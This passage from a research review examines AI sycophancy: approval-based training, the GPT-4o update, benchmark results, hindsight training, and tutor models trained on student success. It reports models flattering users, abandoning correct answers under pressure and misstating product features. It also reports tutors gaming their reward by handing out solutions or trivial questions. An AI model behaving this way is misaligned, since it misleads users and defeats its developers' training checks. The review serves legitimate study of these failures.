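Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty themselves, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting points for agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. To use the penalty, a developer has to know which beliefs are false, which requires something like the independent answer key for a comprehension test. The developer also needs a reliable way to detect agreement. A reply such as "Lots of people find that food helps" doesn't clearly endorse the ibuprofen, but a user could easily take it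 as a yes. If the detector misses such hints, training may teach the model to use them.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, users approved of an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI's own staff had doubts about. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. By OpenAI's account, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

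OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including the new reward for thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations can sometimes make sycophancy worse.

The checks before release did not catch the problem. Automatic tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the version based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

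OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the clicks contributed. The case is better evidence that relying on approval to test whether a model is ready can lead a company to release a sycophantic model because users like it.

### Flattery without factual mistakes

Much of what OpenAI described had little to do with facts. Someone who writes, "I was right to walk out on my sister's wedding, wasn't I?" may have no false belief to correct. Researchers therefore also measure social sycophancy, protecting the user's self-image too much. An assistant might do this by validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct advice or accepting a questionable account of what happened.

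Cheng and colleagues studied social sycophancy in a paper in Science in March 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* that people told users they had acted rightly in 39% of cases, while the average for 11 models was 49 percentage points higher. In experiments with 2,405 participants, those who talked to a sycophantic AI became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted the AI more and were keener to use it again.

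Other measurements from 2026 vary widely:

- *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) tested how often 17 models reversed their position. The rate ranged from 5.3% of topics for Gemini-3-Flash to 55.7% for Mistral-7B, and more capable models tended to do better.
- *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) looked at models that handle images as well as text, using questions they could answer correctly without pressure. It found sycophancy in the reasoning of Gemini-3-Flash-Preview 6.0% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 23.9% and GPT-5.4-Mini 34.0%.
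- Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that GPT-5.4-mini shared the user's stated opinion 72–80% of the time on three sets of questions, where 50% would be neutral. When they gave it both sides of the same quarrel separately, it told both people they were in the right in 25% of cases.
- *FIGS* (2026) tested newer models on conversations with several turns. It recorded severe sycophancy in 12 of 390 samples from GPT-6-Astra, 50 from GPT-5.6-Sol and 81 from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

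These figures don't give a single rate or even a stable ranking. Gemini's Flash models did best in two of the studies, but a newer Flash model had the most severe failures among the models compared in *FIGS*. A model can also stick to a fact when a user disputes it and still side with the user in every quarrel.

### How much of this comes from approval training?

Tests of finished models can't show which stage of training made them sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested three open models whose developers had released a version from each stage. The table gives each model's sycophancy score, as a percentage, after supervised fine-tuning and after training on preferences.

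| Type of sycophancy | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual: drops a correct answer when challenged | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Opinion: sides with the user's stated view | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Social: protects the user's self-image | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it in four others. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, and Yang and colleagues attribute much of it to developers' choice of training examples. Supervised fine-tuning used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training.

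This is strong evidence that approval training isn't the only cause, but it doesn't contradict Shapira and colleagues, whose condition allows training to increase or reduce agreement. The preference data did lean towards agreement. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly replies activated an internal pattern linked to sycophancy in each model, and the replies raters had chosen scored higher on average than those they had rejected.

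Approval may also have influenced the models indirectly. Many of the supervised fine-tuning examples came from larger AI models that had been through preference training, so the small models could have picked up habits that raters had rewarded. The three models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues reached a partly different result in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), which tested 13 versions of five lines of models. Models trained only on the initial mass of text rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, while every version with further training did drop answers for this reason. Yang and colleagues, however, found that such early models gave up correct answers 59–78% of the time. Early models have not yet learned to hold a conversation, so the results may depend heavily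 on how researchers prompt them and which garbled replies they discard. Neither study suggests that fixing the preference data alone would be enough.

Rewarding correct answers doesn't always reduce sycophancy either. OLMo 3's opinion sycophancy rose most, from 81.8% to 93.5%, in a final training stage that rewarded answers a computer could check.

### Do users approve of an assistant that disagrees?

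Naveed and Fain also had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with GPT-5.4-mini. Some talked to the ordinary version, some to an "objective" version instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and others to one of two versions instructed to be more agreeable.

In separate tests, the objective version still gave the correct answer 82% of the time after repeated pressure from a mistaken user, compared with 60% for the ordinary version. Yet people rated the objective version lower, by 0.78 points out of five for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Making the assistant more agreeable than usual didn't significantly improve its ratings, perhaps because the ordinary version was already agreeable enough.

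Tone could explain some of this, since the objective version may have sounded colder as well as disagreeing more. The discussions were also about matters of opinion, so participants weren't choosing a wrong answer over a right one. Still, a developer who selected models by these ratings would have rejected the one that most reliably kept to the truth.

*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) reports that Hall and Hart found a similar split among 438 people who discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. Participants enjoyed a chatbot that affirmed their views more than one that challenged them, but felt they had learned more from the challenging one. Both findings are self-ratings, so neither shows what participants understood.

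### Choosing a plan that doesn't help

Approval can also mislead when there is nothing to agree with. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell which of two AI-written plans will help them. Their 126 participants worked on 300 multi-step maths and trivia questions, each with two plans that guided people towards the answer without giving it away.

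Participants saw both plans and chose the one they thought would help them answer more accurately or quickly. They then had three minutes to follow one of the two, chosen at random, with a calculator or web search. This produced 5,584 comparisons between plans and 4,388 attempts to use one.

The researchers measured how helpful each plan was by combining people's accuracy and speed, adjusting for how good each person was at the questions. The plan that most people preferred was also the more helpful one for 52.0% of maths questions and 55.7% of trivia questions, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers also tried to identify the more helpful plan using GPT-4o's judgements, scores from six reward models, and how well an AI agent did with each plan. Each of these methods was right less than 63% of the time.

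Plans were assigned at random, and people were about as accurate and as fast with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen. The majority was wrong about what helped in general, and people don't seem to have known what suited them personally either.

People seem to have judged the plans partly by appearance. They preferred plans with fewer and shorter steps, and for trivia, plans that reused words from the question. For one trivia question involving the film director Andrew Stanton, people preferred a plan that told them to look for his "biggest box office hit" over one that told them to look for his "major films". The first wording led several of them to the wrong film. Only 67% of those who used that plan answered correctly, while everyone who used the other plan did.

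The measure of helpfulness is uncertain because each plan had only about seven attempts. Even a perfect judge would sometimes have disagreed with it, especially when two plans were almost equally good. The participants also chose before trying either plan. They might have judged better afterwards, which is the reason for collecting feedback on outcomes.

The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that people can recognise a helpful plan by looking at it. It is not evidence that approval causes sycophancy, because no participant stated a belief that a plan could agree with, and preferring short plans is different from preferring to be told you are right. The study is still relevant to sycophancy because reward models can learn whatever biases raters have. The reward models it tested matched people's preferences better than they matched what helped. On maths questions, for example, one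 of them picked the preferred plan 66.7% of the time and the helpful one 51.3%.

### Could better approval be enough?

One could still argue for keeping approval as the training signal, because it carries real information. Raters usually preferred an explained correction to flattery, and OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI includes whether users like a reply among its reward signals, yet its GPT-4.1-mini reversed its position on only 6.7% of topics in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*. Training partly on approval evidently doesn't make a model give in every time.

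Better raters would help with some mistakes. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's judgements or giving raters assistance. If five raters each have a 60% chance of recognising that ibuprofen is unsafe with warfarin, and they judge independently, the majority will be right 68% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, because most people believe that taking ibuprofen with food makes it safe, the majority will be right just 32% of the time. More raters help only if most of them can spot the mistake. One pharmacist with a reference book would judge medical advice better than a crowd.

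Developers can also change how they use the reward model. Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation before scoring it, and the highest-scoring replies were then less sycophantic. To measure how much room for improvement remained, they had a model instructed to be sycophantic write 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions, then selected the highest-scoring one. About 75% of the selected replies were sycophantic when the ordinary reward model did the scoring, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge that always preferred the truth did it. In that last 25%, the model had presumably written no truthful reply to choose, so better rating couldn't have helped.

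After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI decided to add tests for sycophancy before release and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users like the model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also announced that the company would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That might catch advice that pleases people today and annoys them next month, but it would miss bad advice that people never discover was bad.

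Reducing agreement has a drawback too. In *FIGS*, a prompt that told models to be factual made every model less sycophantic but also more likely to withhold validation that the user deserved. Gemini 3.8 Flash withheld it in 41.8% of such cases, up from 5.5%. Anthropic likewise reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses.

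The case for fixing approval-based training is therefore strongest where someone can look up the answer. A developer can hire pharmacists to rate replies about ibuprofen and penalise the model for approving it. For the user who walked out on a sister's wedding, there may be no answer to look up, and the developer would first have to decide how much sympathy the user deserves.

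## What happens when models are trained on how users fare afterwards?

A rating given right after a conversation can't reflect what happens next. The person with the sprained ankle may give a thumbs-up to advice that leads to a bleed a week later. Some researchers have therefore trained models on later results, such as whether a customer bought a suitable television or a student could solve a maths problem. No published study appears to have trained an assistant on real users' comprehension scores and then measured its sycophancy. The experiments on later results come closest, but most use simulated people, and some reward a rating rather than a test score.

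### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, kept ratings as the training signal but let evaluators see how things turned out before rating. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), works like this for a shopping chatbot:

1. A customer talks to the chatbot.
2. The customer decides what to buy, if anything.
3. A language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer needed.
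4. An evaluator who knows the outcome compares two such interactions and picks the better one.
5. The developers train the chatbot on these choices, as in ordinary approval training.

Without step 3, the evaluator has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess by exaggerating. Exaggerating no longer helps the chatbot once the evaluator knows the outcome.

Some errors in the simulated outcomes are tolerable, because they don't depend on what the chatbot said and so don't reward it for misleading users. But they can still do harm. For example, if the simulator wrongly predicts that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin, evaluators will approve of bad advice even in hindsight.

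The simulation also has to look far enough ahead. Suppose each step into the future counts for γ times as much as the one before, and the benefit to the user at any one step varies by at most R. Liang and colleagues show that stopping after N steps misjudges the difference between two assistants by at most

γ^(N+1)·R/(1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and R is 1, the largest possible difference between two assistants is 10. The error could be as large as 3.1 after 10 steps, but no more than 0.05 after 50. Customers soon discover whether a television suits them, but if someone takes ibuprofen with warfarin, a bleed might take weeks to appear, and most people who combine them for a night or two won't have one. For medical advice, the simulation would therefore have to show evaluators the risk, not just one likely outcome.

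### Two hundred shoppers

In the shopping task, a customer chooses between three products, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot has all these details, but the customer has to ask about the features and sometimes the prices. The customer needs a product with one particular feature and may also want the lowest price.

Liang and colleagues score the purchase by its "true utility". Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. For a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution, one set of options looked like this:

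| Option | Price | Resolution | True utility if bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K | 0.77 |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 |
| C | $1,438 | 8K | 1 |

A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that B had 8K resolution, and the simulated customer bought B. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

During training, the model Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customer, the evaluator and the outcomes. One chatbot trained on immediate ratings earned an average satisfaction of 0.97 from simulated customers, on a scale from −1 to 1, but their true utility was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. With hindsight training, satisfaction was 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18.

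The researchers then tested another pair of chatbots on 200 real people, with 100 using each. Participants asked about the products, made a choice and rated the service. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers decided whether to keep or return their purchase.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
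|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either one. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the first rating did not correlate significantly with how well people had done.

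This is strong evidence that hindsight training helped people choose, at least in this shop. But the chatbots' replies were written in advance, and participants shopped for a feature the researchers had assigned them. People spending their own money might ask more questions.

The study is weaker evidence about comprehension, because the training signal was still a rating. A customer could buy the right television by following a recommendation without knowing what 8K means. The choice in this task depends on one or two facts, so doing well is nearly the same as being correctly informed. The person with the sprained ankle needs to understand more than that to avoid the naproxen.

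Liang and colleagues also measured sycophancy, using a benchmark that checks how much a model's answers shift when the user's stated preferences change. Lower scores are better. The score was 0.685 before either kind of training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after hindsight training. These changes are in the expected direction but small, and the paper gives no margin of error for them. Even so, training on shopping conversations alone may have affected answers on other subjects.

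### A satisfied customer who paid too much

Hindsight only corrects mistakes that the evaluator finds out about. In one example, a simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Both option A, at $950, and option B, at $770, had them. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only A, so the customer paid $180 more than necessary. The evaluator would learn that A had adjustable racks, but not that B did too.

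Liang and colleagues call this a failure of partial hindsight. They also tried giving evaluators full information, which would reveal the cheaper dishwasher, but real users rarely get that. Someone whose assistant tells them to avoid every painkiller while on warfarin won't have a bleed caused by ibuprofen, and may never learn that they could have taken paracetamol. Asking them "What could you take instead?" would expose the omission immediately, provided the answer key came from a pharmacist and not from the assistant's reply.

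### Tutors that give away the answer

Researchers who train AI tutors have gone a step closer to a comprehension reward, because their training signal includes a test. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small language model to discuss maths problems with a student played by another model. After each conversation, the student attempted the problem several times. Judge models also checked whether the tutor had been helpful and had avoided giving away the solution. The reward was

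r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1)·λ

Here r_sol is the proportion of the student's attempts that were correct. r_ped is 1 if every judge accepted the conversation and 0 otherwise, so λ is the penalty for poor teaching.

Suppose a student gets nine out of ten attempts right after hearing the answer, and six out of ten after good hints. With a penalty of λ for giving the answer, the model's average reward is 0.9 − λ for giving the answer and 0.6 for giving hints, so giving the answer gets the higher reward when λ is below 0.3. On a harder problem, where hints lead to only two correct attempts out of ten, giving the answer gets the higher reward when λ is below 0.7.

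The tutors' behaviour broadly fits this reasoning:

| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

With no penalty, training on the student's success tripled how often the tutor gave away the solution. Some tutors trained with a low penalty reduced the work to a trivial sum, such as "2+3=?", despite instructions not to. The figures don't fall smoothly as the penalty rises, so small differences between rows probably mean little.

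This happened because the student was tested on the same problem with the conversation still in view. If the tutor had written "the answer is 42", the student could copy it. A consent quiz has the same weakness when its questions repeat sentences from the form, but in the tutor's case, training also pushes the model towards replies that exploit the weakness.

Rewarding good teaching without testing the student isn't enough either. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues removed the student's score from the reward and kept only the judges' approval, the solve rate rose by 7.6 points. LearnLM 2.0, Google's specialised tutoring model, gave away the solution in 0.9% of conversations, but its students improved by only 4.3 points.

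### Testing on a new problem

The obvious remedy is to test the student on a different problem that needs the same method. Macina, Kapur and Sachan did this in *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), using 8,671 pairs of problems. The tutor discussed one problem, and the student then attempted the other, which had different numbers or a different story. They also hid all the tutor's messages, so the student could use only its own.

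The reward depended on how much of the possible improvement the student had made:

gain = (score after − score before)/(1 − score before)

A student who could solve the new problem 40% of the time before the conversation and 55% afterwards would have a gain of 0.15/0.60, or 0.25. If the score fell, the gain was the difference between the two scores. The tutor was also penalized if it said anything false or gave away the solution.

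To find out what each part contributed, the researchers removed one at a time from their smallest tutor:

| Training method | Gain on new problems | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% |
| No penalty for falsehoods or giving away the solution | 0.23 | 61% |
| Test on the same problem instead of a new one | 0.23 | 47% |

Changing the problem was therefore not enough to stop the tutor from giving away solutions. A student that had seen a worked solution could write out the method in its own words, and that text stayed visible during the test. The tutor gained almost nothing by giving away solutions, but it wasn't penalized either, so training did not discourage it. Each row comes from a single training run, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

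An assistant is sometimes right to give away the answer. It should tell someone on warfarin to avoid ibuprofen, and making them work it out from hints would be irresponsible. In advice, the equivalent fault would be coaching the user for the test, for example by adding, "If anyone asks about naproxen, say that it carries the same risk." The penalty for falsehoods is more directly useful for advice, because it stops a model from earning a reward by clearly explaining something untrue.

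The tutor also stopped asking students to work independently, while the share of its moves that asked them to justify an answer rose from 9.0% to 21.8%. Independent work might have helped students with later problems, but each training conversation covered only one problem, so the test could not reward that benefit. Training on a comprehension test given minutes after medical advice could likewise make an assistant less likely to teach users how to check a leaflet next time.

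### Easier questions and better-looking lessons

A tutor can also raise a student's score by asking easier questions. In *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) rewarded LLM tutors partly for the predicted chance that the student's next reply would be correct and partly for teaching quality, as graded by GPT-4o. The predicted chance of a correct reply was 65% for the trained tutor, 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for human tutors.

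One student had to work out the profit on strawberries bought at $50 a dozen and sold at $30 a half-dozen. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and asked for the total. The trained tutor asked, "how much is $50 divided by 2?" The student's predicted chance of replying correctly was 59% after GPT-4o's question and 84% after the trained tutor's. Breaking a problem into steps can be good teaching, but a student who can divide 50 by 2 may still not understand profit.

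Two university students ranked the replies by how likely each was to produce a correct answer, and on average they put the trained tutor first. Nobody tested the replies on real students. The two raters' rankings barely agreed with each other (correlation 0.06) or with the model that supplied the reward (0.08). Scarlatos and colleagues point out that many of the replies were nearly tied, but the result still gives little reason to trust either the model or the human raters to predict what would help a student.

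*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is further from a comprehension reward because it did not use a student's test score. For each conversation with a simulated student, a judge model scored the tutor on eight qualities, including accuracy, adapting to the student and emotional support. In blind comparisons, experienced teachers preferred the trained tutor to its untrained version, with a preference score of 66% (50% would be a tie), but they preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash to the trained tutor.

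The judge model agreed with teachers 82% of the time about which of two conversations was better. Training on its scores therefore resembles training on approval from expert raters. Teachers may recognise good lessons better than students do, but the experiment doesn't show whether anyone learned more from them.

### Rewarding what a listener understood

One experiment rewarded comprehension directly and then tested the result on people, though the messages were very simple. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe one of four pictures so that a listener could pick it out. Another model played the listener during training, and the researchers rewarded the shortest description that led that listener to the right picture.

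With human listeners, the trained model's descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter over a game, while listeners' success rose by 16%. So training on a simulated listener can carry over to real ones, at least when the listener only has to recognise a picture. A version rewarded only for success was more accurate but much wordier. When the researchers rewarded only brevity and tested the result on a model listener, accuracy fell almost to chance.

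This reward works like a reply-based answer key, so in medical advice it would encourage an assistant to convey even a dangerous mistake clearly. Vaduguru and colleagues also warn that a model trained to persuade efficiently could recommend a product while omitting important information.

Other training methods use a model as the listener but define success differently. In *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025), a second model reads the first model's reasoning without its final answer. The first model earns up to half a point for getting the answer right, and more if its reasoning makes the listener favour the correct answer. This is closer to scoring against an independent answer key. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring a model's explanation of itself by how well someone could use it to predict the model's behaviour. An accurate explanation of a foolish rule, such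 as refusing any request that contains the word "bomb", would score well. This scoring therefore suits tests of whether users understand the system, but not tests of whether its advice is sound.

### Explanations trained on real people's decisions

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary users by basing the reward on decisions that thousands of people had made. Volunteers read short posts and judged whether a person or an AI had written them. A language model gave hints for each post, such as "Look for informal emotive language", without stating a verdict.

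The original hints did little to help people tell the AI's posts from human ones. Over four months, 2,452 people made 21,263 decisions and got 51.3% right. They labelled 41.2% of the AI's posts as AI-written, but also 38.8% of the human posts.

The researchers used these decisions to train a simulator that predicts how people will respond to a given post and set of hints. They then trained a language model to write hints that would lead the simulated reader to the right answer. If q is the predicted chance of a correct decision, the reward is

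r = 1 + ln q

with a minimum of −5. Hints that give readers an 80% chance of being right earn 0.78, while hints that give them a 10% chance earn −1.30. The formula therefore punishes seriously misleading hints much more than it rewards good ones.

A new group of 693 people then tested the trained hints against three alternatives. The figures allow for differences between participants and between posts:

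| How the researchers trained the hints | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| On real people's decisions | 63.7% |
| On decisions by a model playing the participants | 55.1% |
| On an AI judge's preferences between hints | 51.0% |

The third alternative, rewarding the model for its own correct verdicts, did no better than 55.1%. Hints trained on real decisions also helped with both kinds of post, so they made people better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious of AI.

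The comparison with preference training needs some care because an AI, not users, supplied the preferences. When a post was written by an AI, the AI judge favoured hints that suggested a human author in more than 83% of cases. Human raters might have made different mistakes.

Shu and colleagues measured the decisions people made while they could see the hints, not what they had learned. The hints could also imply a verdict. For example, calling a phrase "neatly balanced" suggests that an AI wrote it, while calling it "informal" suggests that a person did. Some participants may have improved by picking up on the model's opinion. Asking them to judge new posts without hints would have shown whether their own judgment had improved.

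### Can a model stand in for a learner?

Developers use simulated people because training requires thousands of conversations. The two studies that compared simulated people with real ones reached different results. Liang and colleagues asked 30 people to compare two chatbots in each of ten shopping scenarios, and the model simulating people preferred the same chatbot as the majority every time. With only ten scenarios, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 69%. Shu and colleagues found that hints trained on a model's decisions helped people much less than hints trained on real people's decisions.

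The difference may come from the information the model starts with. A simulated shopper isn't given a television's resolution until the chatbot mentions it, and neither is a person. But a model simulating a participant in the study of AI-written posts got 76.4% right because it could already recognise much of the AI's writing, so it was a poor guide to which hints a person would need.

Medical advice has the same problem. A model playing the person with the sprained ankle probably already has the information that taking ibuprofen with warfarin is dangerous, so it could pass the test even after a terrible explanation. The developer would then have almost no way to tell good explanations from bad ones.

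Telling the model to act ignorant doesn't reliably solve this. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models can't "unknow" what they have learned, even when they play novices. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls it competence leakage when a simulated learner shows knowledge it is supposed to lack. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes a study of language learners by Hayakawa and Saggion, in which prompts that weakened a model lowered its scores but didn't reliably reproduce learners' mistakes.

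Macina and colleagues instead used a small model as the student without telling it to act like one, so its mistakes were real. Even this student doesn't learn as a person does, because its underlying knowledge never changes and anything it has "learned" exists only in the text of the conversation. It can't forget the lesson by the following week or hide its confusion out of embarrassment. They also warn that a tutor may adapt to the weaknesses of the one student it trains with.

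Simulated students can give realistic replies without learning as real students do. When Chang and colleagues mixed their simulator's replies with those of real students, experts identified the source correctly only 61.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is a good result for single replies, but it doesn't show that an explanation that helps a simulated student would help a real one. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025), a review of the field, considers simulated students suitable for early studies but not a substitute for real ones when the stakes are high.

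Training the simulator on records of real people seems more promising. Besides the study of AI-written posts, *StudentSim* (2026) did this for chess. The tutor suggested how to improve a real student's bad move, and earned a reward if the simulated student then chose a better move. This produced a better tutor than using GPT-5.4 as the simulated student, although the researchers call their work a proof of concept.

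Testing with real learners is still the best check on the result. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in UK classrooms in which students who made a mistake got written hints, a human tutor or a supervised session with LearnLM. Students did better on the next unit after either kind of tutoring than after hints. The estimated advantage of human tutors over hints was 4.6 percentage points, but the interval ran from −0.7 to 9.7, so even this trial could not measure it precisely.

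Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that researchers often assess how well AI tutors appear to teach, but much less often test whether people learn, can apply what they learned to something new, or remember it later. A developer who trained an assistant to explain medicines to simulated patients would need to test for these outcomes in real patients before relying on the assistant.

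## Would training on measured understanding resist sycophancy better?

Training on measured understanding would probably make an assistant better at resisting users' false beliefs, as long as the answer key is independent of the assistant's reply. It would do less to reduce flattery, and perhaps nothing to stop the assistant from taking the user's side in a quarrel. Without a direct experiment, these conclusions rest partly on reasoning about which replies would earn the most reward, and partly on evidence from teaching, reading research and other kinds of AI training.

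### Why it might work

Users can like a reply because it was kind, agreed with them or sounded expert. None of this raises a comprehension score unless the user also learns something the test covers. Suppose an assistant tells the person with the sprained ankle, "Everyone reacts differently to painkillers, so trust your instincts." This is inoffensive, but it won't help the person decide whether to take naproxen. A reply that recommends paracetamol without mentioning the limit would also lose marks if the test includes a question about it.

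Studies of teaching show that students can prefer classes in which they learn less. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, researchers randomly assigned physics students to lectures by highly rated instructors or to classes where they actively worked on the same material. Students in the active classes learned more but felt they had learned less. According to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, the lecture students also enjoyed their classes more and were keener to have all their physics courses taught that way. A university that chose its teaching methods by these ratings would have kept the lectures.

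Students don't always misjudge their learning like this. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that students at this stage of their education may be better at judging what they have learned. Someone asking an assistant about an unfamiliar medicine is probably more like the physics students.

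### Which kinds of sycophancy would it reduce?

A model can be sycophantic in one way but not another. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out that two models with the same overall sycophancy score may fail for different reasons and need different fixes. The effect of a comprehension reward also depends on whether the answer key is based on the model's reply or on the facts.

| Kind of sycophancy | Reply-based key | Independent key |
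|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a false belief | Can encourage it | Discourages it |
| Flattery | Mostly ignores it | Discourages inflated praise of the user's work if the test covers its quality, but ignores other compliments |
| Hiding bad news | Ignores or encourages it | Discourages it if the test covers the bad news |
| Vague hedging | Discourages it | Discourages it, but may also discourage honest uncertainty |
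| Taking the user's side in a quarrel | Can encourage it | Mostly ignores it |

Flattery such as "What a thoughtful question!" neither helps nor harms a user's score, so the reward gives a model no reason to stop writing it. However, *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of something the user has produced. If an assistant told a user that their weak short story was ready to publish, a test could ask, "What would an editor want changed?" and an editor could supply the correct answers. The inflated praise would then lower the user's score, and with it the model's reward.

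Reducing agreement won't necessarily reduce flattery. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's internal activity when it agreed with false claims, agreed with true claims and praised the user, and found a separate pattern for each. Strengthening the pattern for agreeing with false claims made the model agree with them more often but barely changed the other two behaviours. Training might still change all three together.

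**Hiding bad news.** Suppose someone pastes in a surveyor's report on a house they love and asks, "Nothing too serious, is it?" The report says the roof needs replacing, but the assistant mentions only a dripping tap and some peeling paint. A reply-based test would ask about the tap and the paint, and the user would get full marks. A surveyor writing an independent key would ask about the most expensive repair, but the test would still not detect omissions the surveyor hadn't thought to ask about.

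People seem slightly more likely to approve of vague replies. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of replies from datasets that developers use to train models on approval. In pairs about personal advice, 58% of the preferred replies were indirect, compared with 54% of the rejected ones. In a larger general dataset, the figures were 47% and 41%. Training on a comprehension test would discourage vagueness, since users can't learn much from a reply that doesn't commit to anything.

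But a sycophantic reply can also sound too certain. Naveed and Fain told one of their agreeable chatbots to be reassuring and express little doubt. If every question has a definite answer, a comprehension reward could teach a model to behave the same way. The correct answer to some questions should therefore be "nobody knows."

Cheng and colleagues also used 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by writers whom other users had judged not to be at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's point of view, and the researchers gave both versions to 11 models. In 48% of cases, on average, the models told both people that they were not in the wrong. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

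Training for truthfulness may not reduce sycophancy much. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model tuned to be truthful still sided with both people in a dispute 62% of the time, compared with 67% for the ordinary version. It also accepted users' unsupported assumptions more often (90% versus 81%). A comprehension reward based on factual questions could easily have the same weakness.

A test could instead ask someone who walked out on a sister's wedding, "How might your sister describe what happened?" This question would favour replies that help the user consider her view, without requiring anyone to decide who was right. But the assistant has heard only one side, so it could score well by making up a plausible account of the other.

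### Antibiotics for a cold

Whether training on measured understanding resists sycophancy depends heavily on the answer key, as an invented example shows. A user writes, "I've got a cold, so I need antibiotics, don't I?" They don't, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics don't work on viruses. Suppose the model is equally likely to write any of four replies. The table gives each reply's average approval and comprehension scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

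| | Approval | Reply-based key | Independent key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear correction | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Dense correction, full of jargon | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Clear agreement | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Vague reply | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Covariance of agreement with reward** | **+0.063** | **+0.078** | **−0.091** |

As in Shapira and colleagues' analysis, gentle training makes the model agree more often if the covariance is positive and less often if it is negative. Let A be 1 for the agreeing reply and 0 for the others. For approval, the average of A times the reward is 0.90/4, or 0.225. The average of A is 0.25 and the average reward is 0.65, so

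Cov(A, r) = 0.225 − 0.25 × 0.65 = 0.0625

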